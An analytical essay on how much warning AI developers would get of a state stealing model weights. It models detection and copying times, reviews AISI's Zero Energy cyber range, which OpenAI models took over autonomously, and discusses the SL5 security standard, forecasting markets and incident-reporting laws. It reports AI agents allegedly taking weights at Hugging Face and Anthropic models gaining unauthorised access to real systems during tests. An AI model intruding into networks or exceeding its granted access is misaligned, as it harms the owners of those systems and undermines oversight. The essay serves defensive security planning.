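| Copying takes 3 months, at a third of the detection rate | 43 percent | 3.8 months | 33 days | 51 percent |
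| Every stage takes half as long | 63 percent | 0.8 months | None | 20 percent |
| Every stage takes half as long, at twice the detection rate | 43 percent | 1.3 months | 6 days | 33 percent |

Based on these inputs, therefore, an estimated 13 to 73 percent of thefts would finish undetected. That range is too wide to predict how much warning a developer would get, but the calculation is still useful for comparing defences.

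Without intelligence about the preparation, for example, the share of thefts that finish undetected rises only from 43 to 48 percent. But the mean warning falls by a month, because the rare campaigns that an intelligence service discovers early leave the most time.

Stretching the copying from one month to three cuts the unseen share to about 26 percent if the thieves are as easy to notice each month as before. If the slower copying is only a third as noticeable, the unseen share stays at 43 percent. Slower copying still helps a developer that discovers the thieves before the copying starts, because they then need two more months on average to finish. The mean warning therefore rises from 2.7 to 3.8 months, even though the developer catches no more thieves.

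### Assumptions that could fail

Multiplying the chances is valid only if the stages are independent. Suppose half of all developers notice thieves at twice the rates in the example and the other half never notice them. The average detection rate is the same, but 61 percent of thefts finish unnoticed.

Detection rates and finishing rates are unlikely to be constant either. Intruders may be easiest to notice in their first days, while they are still finding their way around, and a warning from another victim could make them much easier to notice later. The exponential distribution fits copying especially poorly, because file size and connection speed largely determine how long copying takes. If every stage lasted exactly its mean length, 36 percent of thefts would finish unseen instead of 43 percent. The mean warning time would fall to about two months, and the median would rise to about 20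 days.

Attackers' methods can also improve suddenly, which would make rates from past cases a poor guide. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one, according to Daily Sabah. If a developer relies on encryption to protect its stored weights, a stage it expected to take months might take much less time.

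The calculation also assumes that discovery doesn't change what the thieves do, but thieves who realise they have been discovered may rush. If all those discovered during access and spread could start copying at once, the mean warning would fall from 2.7 to 1.6 months. That is a worst case, because many of them wouldn't have reached the weights yet, and others would give up. The risk that thieves will rush gives the developer a reason to keep a discovery quiet until it is ready to shut them out.

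Finally, the calculation covers only one attempt. If discovery always stops an attempt and the state tries again under the same conditions, the chance that at least one theft goes undetected until it is complete is 67 percent after two attempts and 81 percent after three. A developer would probably improve its defences after catching the first attempt, but the thieves would also have learned something from it.

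### Does AI speed up thieves more than defenders?

If AI halved the length of every stage of a theft and detection rates stayed the same, the share of thefts that finish undetected, and so give no warning, would rise from 43 to about 63 percent. If defenders used AI to double their detection rates, the share would return to 43 percent, but the warning would still be half as long as before.

The clearest recent evidence on attackers' speed comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built to test AI models. To succeed, a model had to take control of the part of the network where the fictional company did its research. An AI developer might keep its weights in the same part of its own network. AISI had not deliberately planted a route to it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every completed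 run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, released about three months earlier, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

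If access and spread take 15 hours instead of four months, the unseen share rises to 59 percent and the mean warning falls to about a month. Even an instant break-in couldn't raise the share much further, because defenders would still have a chance to notice the preparation and the copying.

An insider with access to the weights produces almost the same result without any AI. For AI 2027, Dean used a January 2025 poll of ten people. They estimated a 51 percent chance that 200 top researchers in a US government AI project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project selected its staff to avoid this.

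There are good reasons not to expect 15-hour break-ins at a real AI company yet. Zero Energy is small, and its software lacked recent security fixes. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one network protection that didn't work properly in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach protected systems sooner than AISI intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI describing this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise", so the 15 hours are a better measure of how long it takes to spread inside a network than of how long it takes to get in.

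AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models showed new behaviour that suggests they can do more than the test measured. Larger budgets or a human helping the model could also improve the results. The test may understate what the models can do and still overstate how easily they would get through a network with people defending it.

The test is much less informative about detection. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. In July, AISI said that its simulated networks also lacked penalties for setting off alerts, so the tests gave a model little reason to avoid detection. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the Zero Energy results don't "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's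 *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI has measured something like *m* for one stage, but it hasn't measured anything about *d*.

Whether a faster intruder is more likely to escape notice depends on how defenders detect intruders. If they rely mostly on a monthly search of their records, an intruder who needs 15 hours will usually be gone before the next search. But if they detect intruders by their actions, such as trying to access hundreds of machines, a model that does four months' work in 15 hours sets off the same alarms in 15 hours, so its chance of getting through unseen doesn't improve. Sustained activity also exposed the Chinese group that used Claude for hacking, though to Anthropic rather than to the organisations under attack.

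AISI's other measurements show rapid progress but are harder to convert into attack times. AISI tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Being able to complete tasks twice as long doesn't mean that models can carry out an attack in half the time, so the doubling rate doesn't justify halving the stages in the calculation every 4.7 months.

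The evidence on defenders is more mixed. Dave Chismon, another senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks would probably increase. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, adds that software makers had released security fixes at record rates since June, while nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Chismon's prediction could still prove right because he was talking about the future, and a count of attacks would miss the quietest state intrusions.

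Fixing software faster mainly lengthens the stages in which thieves get in and spread, because it makes both harder. AI can also help defenders notice intruders, one of the uses that AISI and the NCSC discuss in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. The estimate depends most on how much sooner a security team with AI finds a capable intruder, but neither organisation appears to have published a measurement of this.

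Official judgements have become more urgent but not much more precise. In 2025 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. Axios reported in June that leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) thought AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios also noted that researchers could already find many of the same software flaws without the most advanced models. None of these judgements includes a figure for how much shorter an attack would become.

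OpenAI can monitor and refuse requests, so a state can't yet use a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without restriction unless it has built or stolen one. Haigh expects open-weight models with comparable hacking abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag the best models by four to six months. A state could run those models without being monitored.

Cheap attacks would also make it less reasonable to assume that a state tries only once. RAND allows a standard state operation a budget of up to $10 million, enough for almost 60,000 runs at $168 each. Access to the developer's systems and the risk of discovery would limit attempts more than money would, but a state would have little reason to stop after one failure.

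### What have forecasters predicted?

The calculation starts with a state that has already decided to steal a model. Forecasters have addressed the wider question of whether and when a theft will happen.

In AI 2027, China steals the leading American company's most advanced model in early 2027. Dean compared this with a poll at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Of the 27 people who answered, 21 agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030, four were neutral, and two disagreed.

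In the workshop poll, 78 percent of respondents considered a theft more likely than not. This is not a 78 percent chance of theft, because someone who put the chance at 55 percent and someone who put it at 99 percent would both have agreed. People who attend a workshop on AI security may also be more worried than other security professionals.

AI 2027's assumption that the US government would find out about a theft within a month also draws on a poll. In January 2025, the ten participants put the chance of discovery in under a month at 46.9 percent for a theft in 2027. Dean raised this slightly because the scenario assumes close government involvement. At the constant detection rate implied by Mandiant's espionage median, the chance of discovery in the first month would be only 16 percent. The two numbers measure different things, since Mandiant counts from the start of an intrusion and the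 poll from a completed theft, but ten people's guesses are weak evidence for the higher one.

Prediction markets give probabilities directly, though some have very few participants. In Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of*, people bet play money on whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will disclose before 2027 that it believes its weights were stolen in a cyberattack. The price was 41 percent in May 2026, with 36 traders. An automated trader bet against an announcement twice. In its first comment, it estimated the chance at about 25 percent, because an attack would have to succeed, the thieves would have to take weights rather than something else, and the company would then have to announce the theft. It lowered its estimate to 18 percent in its second comment.

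Requiring all three steps makes an announcement much less likely than a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance of a theft before the deadline, a 40 percent chance that the company discovers a theft in time, and a 50 percent chance that it then announces the theft. The chance of an announcement is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6 percent. A forecaster could therefore be very worried about theft and still give a low forecast for this question.

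Metaculus, another forecasting site, has a narrower question with fewer participants. It asks whether it will be confirmed before 2027 that the AI agents involved in a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took any OpenAI weights. In September, 14 forecasters gave this a 7 percent chance. This would be a theft by AI agents, not by a state, so it belongs with the state forecasts only as a measure of how often people expect a confirmed loss of weights.

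### What can anyone score?

A forecast of an announcement is easy to score. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If none of the four companies announces a theft by the end of December 2026, Manifold's 41 percent will score 0.17 and the 18 percent estimate will score 0.03. That would make the lower estimate the better forecast of an announcement, but the scores won't show whether anyone stole the weights.

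An older question, Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), has already gone through this process. It asked whether a leak or hack would make the weights of OPT-175B, a Meta language model, public by 2023. The 57 forecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and the answer was No, so their score was nearly perfect. They would have scored just as well if a spy had copied the weights and kept them private. One success is also weak evidence of skill, because a forecast of 5 percent would have scored well too.

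A question's rules can matter as much as its probability. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, another Manifold question, requires both the theft and the public attribution to happen before 2030. The model must have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the developer or its parent company must have annual revenue above $500 million. A government, the victim, a major security company or a thorough newspaper investigation has to name Russian actors specifically, so an accusation against unnamed "state-sponsored actors" doesn't count. The market put the chance at 50 percent, but only three people had traded, which is too few for that figure to mean much.

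By contrast, Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system* covers any theft or leak of a frontier developer's model weights before 2030. A leak by one careless employee would count, even if no state were involved, so its forecasts can't be compared directly with those about Russia.

A state would prefer to keep its theft secret, but forecasting questions that can be scored tend to leave out secret thefts. The person who set up Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* promised to avoid questions that are "impossible to resolve accurately". That is sensible for a market, but it means the markets mostly cover thefts that become public.

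Some of the assumptions behind the theft in AI 2027 can already be compared with events. Dean expected the leading American company to reach security level 3 by December 2026. A Financial Times report, as summarised by Daily Sabah, puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. This is close to Dean's forecast, although Dean defined the levels differently from RAND.

Dean also expected the company's best AI at that point to complete half of the hacking tasks that would take a top five-person team five hours, or 25 person-hours. AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated attack that would take one expert about 20 hours. The forecast doesn't look too fast, though one attack can't represent all hacking tasks. These comparisons make the scenario's early-2027 date somewhat more plausible, but they don't show whether China would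 try to steal a model then or would succeed.

A confirmed theft in early 2027 would support the forecast. If the year passes without one, the forecast still won't be clearly wrong, because a theft could stay hidden for years.

Undiscovered thefts would also distort the score for the forecast about discovery within a month. If China stole ten models in 2027, and the US government discovered three within a month, one after a year and the other six never, the true share would be 30 percent, well below the poll's 46.9 percent. But anyone scoring the forecast would know of only four thefts, three of them discovered within a month, and would conclude that the participants had been too pessimistic.

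## How much warning do developers and governments need in order to act?

Developers and governments need enough time to choose a response and carry it out, which can take an hour or several years depending on the response. In April 2026, contractors who labelled data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day.

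The contractors never reached the weights, but noticing them a day earlier would have helped Anthropic far more than eliminating the 90 minutes. Other responses take so long that even months of warning would not be enough.

### From 90 minutes to several years

The fastest responses are cancelling accounts and disconnecting machines. The technical work takes minutes or hours, but deciding whether to do it causes much of the delay, because disconnecting a data centre also cuts off its customers. Some intruders leave little time to decide. CyberScoop describes a criminal case in which intruders went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

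A developer can decide faster by agreeing beforehand who may cut a connection and on what evidence. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible improvements, and incident response plans ranked third for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, but response plans are cheap enough that this conflict of interest matters less here than for some of their other recommendations.

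Developers need longer to move the weights and screen staff. RAND (2024) recommended gathering all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access and setting up programmes to detect insider threats. It judged that developers could do all this within a year, but few had done so at the time. In an emergency, a developer could probably move one model's weights within weeks. Checking the backgrounds of hundreds of employees would be harder to rush.

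Rebuilding data centres to withstand a state's top-priority operations takes longest. In the April 2025 scenario AI 2027, Dean assumed that getting from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months, even if the government made it a top priority and AI systems were better than people at cybersecurity. Nobody has tested this estimate. Security professionals polled at a workshop leaned towards thinking that level 5 would take more than six months and need top-priority government help.

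The last column is based on the worked example in the previous section. It gives the share of theft campaigns in which the developer is warned early enough to carry out each response before the copying ends.

| Response | Time needed | Campaigns with enough warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel an account or cut a connection | 1 day | 57 percent |
| Move the weights to a few isolated machines | 1 month | 42 percent |
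| Screen everyone who can reach the weights | 3 months | 27 percent |
| Switch to level 5 with the buildings and chips ready | 6 months | 15 percent |
| Go from level 3 to level 5 | 12 months | 5 percent |

The first three times are rough guesses, and the percentages depend on the example's invented inputs. An instant response would do little better than one that takes a day, because in 43 percent of these campaigns nobody notices anything until the thieves have the whole file.

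### What the SL5 standard requires

The six-month figure in the table is the goal of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes government specialists and security engineers from AI companies. It wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), focuses on the parts that developers have to plan years ahead.

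| Part | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Network | The developer's protected network has no outside connections. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated areas within it, and hardware limits how fast data can leave them. |
| Buildings | Protected areas follow much of the US standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices and almost no windows. |
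| Chips | AI chips keep their memory hidden from the computer that houses them, run only approved code and encrypt what they send each other. |
| Staff | Employees fall into five levels of vetting. Only those at the highest level may enter protected areas unescorted, and at least two must be present. |
| Suppliers | The developer checks suppliers and inspects components for tampering. It also screens outside data for material meant to corrupt its models. |

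The chips are probably the hardest part to speed up. Their makers have to include the security features before finalising a design, so a developer must request those features years before it needs the chips. Current products fall short because, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and the makers of commercial chips don't claim to protect against physical attacks.

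Buildings also need early planning, because a developer can't easily add shielding and continuous walls to a data centre that is already running. Vetting depends partly on building up an organisation. The draft calls for interviews with the most trusted employees and their referees, and for new checks every 13 to 18 months.

Under the standard, nobody could write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because all code there must be tested and approved first. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and enclaves can't connect directly to each other, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible. One speculative workaround is to carry the training updates between sites once a day.

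A service with millions of customers could hardly run under these rules. The draft is mainly meant for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and might gain more from using its best model for research than from selling it.

The draft doesn't set the limit on outgoing data, which depends on the size of the model and how long the developer wants a theft to take. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without the government's help, possibly including new legal powers. Thiergart and colleagues also say that the best available screening for corrupted data can't stop sophisticated attackers. So a developer could meet every requirement in the draft and still not withstand the attacks that level 5 is supposed to stop.

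### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter in a report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report. According to Daily Sabah, neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment.

Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* gives more of the Financial Times account. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. Neither account includes a reply from OpenAI.

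Few dispute that Anthropic can't reliably stop a capable state. The company repeated in its August risk report that its protections don't cover such attackers or sophisticated insiders, and added that no frontier developer had reached that standard. The more serious claim is that Anthropic may fall short of level 3, which is meant to withstand criminal groups and insiders. This is plausible because the company excludes sophisticated insiders from what its protections cover.

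Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's controls on the weights. The August report lists ten, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. But Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version, which doesn't identify the six.

If both companies are at level 3 and Dean's 12-month estimate is right, a full government effort beginning in December 2026 would get them to level 5 in December 2027. Without that effort, it would take longer. The Task Force's target is 2028 or 2029.

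### Which measures can wait for a warning?

A developer should start a measure before any warning comes if the measure would take longer to put in place than the warning is likely to last. It can prepare faster measures and wait for a warning before using them. To decide which measures can wait, the shares in the table of responses are a better guide than the mean warning time, which a few very early discoveries inflate.

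Cost matters as well as speed. Let *q* be the chance of a theft campaign in a given year, *L* the loss from a successful theft, *s* the share of campaigns whose warning is too short for the measure, and *a* the chance that some alarm, true or false, would make the developer adopt it that year anyway. If the measure would reliably stop a theft, it is worth having in place beforehand when its yearly cost is less than

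*q × L × s ÷ (1 − a)*

The numerator is the average loss from waiting, and the denominator is the chance that the developer would not have to pay for the measure that year.

Suppose *q* is 10 percent, *L* is $10 billion and *a* is 20 percent. A measure that takes 12 months comes too late in 95 percent of the campaigns in the table, so it is worth paying up to about $1.2 billion a year to have it ready. A measure that takes one day comes too late in 43 percent of them, so it is worth paying up to about $540 million a year.

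Permanently disconnecting a large AI service would cost its developer far more than $540 million a year, so it makes sense to hold that measure in reserve. But requiring a second person to approve access to the weights is cheap. A developer could introduce that rule in a day, but should keep it in place all the time because many thefts would give no warning. Hourly logins also help because they can limit how long a stolen session stays useful, even if nobody notices the theft.

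A developer also has to test the measures it holds in reserve. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting at Anthropic turned off the programs that block dangerous biological requests for all of the roughly 50,000 outside workers who rated its models' answers. It also stopped the company from recording the requests that those programs would have flagged. These weren't controls on the weights, and a later search found no evidence of concerning misuse. Still, if a control in daily use can be off for 11 months before anyone notices, an untested emergency switch could easily fail.

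Some government measures also take a long time. Rosen argued that the companies need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government. An agency can't share a classified warning with a company until someone there has a security clearance. If vetting staff properly requires a new law, a few weeks' warning won't leave enough time to pass it.

### The case against hardening early

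The main objection to level 5 is that a developer would have to pay for special buildings and chips now, and its researchers would work more slowly, to prevent a theft that may never happen. Rosen, who favours stronger protection, agrees that isolating systems and limiting employees' access could slow model development. If only one company accepted these limits, it might lose its lead to a competitor with weaker security, and a state could then steal the competitor's model instead.

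Isolation might also protect a model whose abilities soon become available elsewhere. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a model may lose much of its value to a thief before its developer could finish a year-long rebuild. This is a good argument against starting a rebuild to protect one particular model, but a weaker one against rebuilding to protect later models, since a developer will normally have a newer model that outsiders can't download.

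False alarms are another worry, though they are a bigger problem for developers that wait for a warning than for those that prepare early. A developer that plans to isolate its systems when it sees a threat has to judge whether each alarm is real. Building a secure data centre in advance avoids the need for that judgement.

The Task Force also partly addresses the costs. A developer could order suitable chips and build suitable facilities now, but impose the strictest working rules only when it decides it needs them. It would pay for the buildings early but avoid slowing its research for years. There appears to be no public estimate of the cost, so it is hard to say whether a company could afford it alone. The six-month switch would also be too slow for most of the warnings in the worked example, so a developer would need to begin it when its model became dangerous or valuable enough, whether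 or not anyone had detected a spy.

Waiting could also become riskier. According to the August risk report, the incentive to steal weights grows as developers make it harder to misuse their models through customer accounts or copy them by distillation. New data centres give attackers more places to get in, and some of the companies that run them have weaker security.

Much of the harm from a theft might also fall on people outside the company. Suppose the developer itself would bear only $1 billion of the $10 billion loss in the example. It would then pay at most about $120 million a year for the slow measure, which would be worth about $1.2 billion a year to everyone combined. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in security that companies can't justify commercially. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies should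 "be required to do a lot more". Either approach would help close this gap, and a requirement that applied to every developer would also reduce the disadvantage of acting first.

### Security commitments

A developer can promise to strengthen its security when its models reach a certain level of ability. This fits the rule for slow measures well, because the developer can test its own model without knowing anything about a state's plans. But the threshold has to come early enough, because a developer that starts a 12-month security rebuild on the day its model becomes dangerous will leave the weights poorly protected for the next year.

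Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It doubted that a single company could meet the highest security requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps a public roadmap of goals and regular risk reports.

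The change is a reason not to rely on voluntary thresholds for measures that take years. The newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) predicts that developers will change a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and that they will act cautiously if a model is obviously risky but hasn't technically crossed the threshold. This flexibility may lead to sensible release decisions, but a chip maker or a builder needs a firmer commitment several years in advance.

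Other developers promise less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some have committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

### Reporting deadlines

Laws passed in 2025 focus more on reporting incidents to the authorities than on preventing theft. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but sets no minimum level of protection. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As enacted, the law counts the theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a state copied a model and used it quietly, the developer might therefore never have to report the theft.

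New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, explicitly including the exfiltration of weights.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for US federal rules, would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. These reports would be too infrequent to warn of a theft in progress, but they could help governments see which companies need years of security work.

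Reporting incidents promptly can help other developers find problems they have missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). According to thezvi, the company found them only when events at OpenAI led it to search its old records. A report of stolen weights could lead every other developer to do a similar search.

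All three deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident. If a state attacked a second company a week after stealing the first one's weights, a report within 72 hours of the theft could arrive in time to help, but one after 15 days would be too late. If the first company took 122 days to notice the theft, Mandiant's median for espionage cases, a report under either deadline would come too late to help the second.
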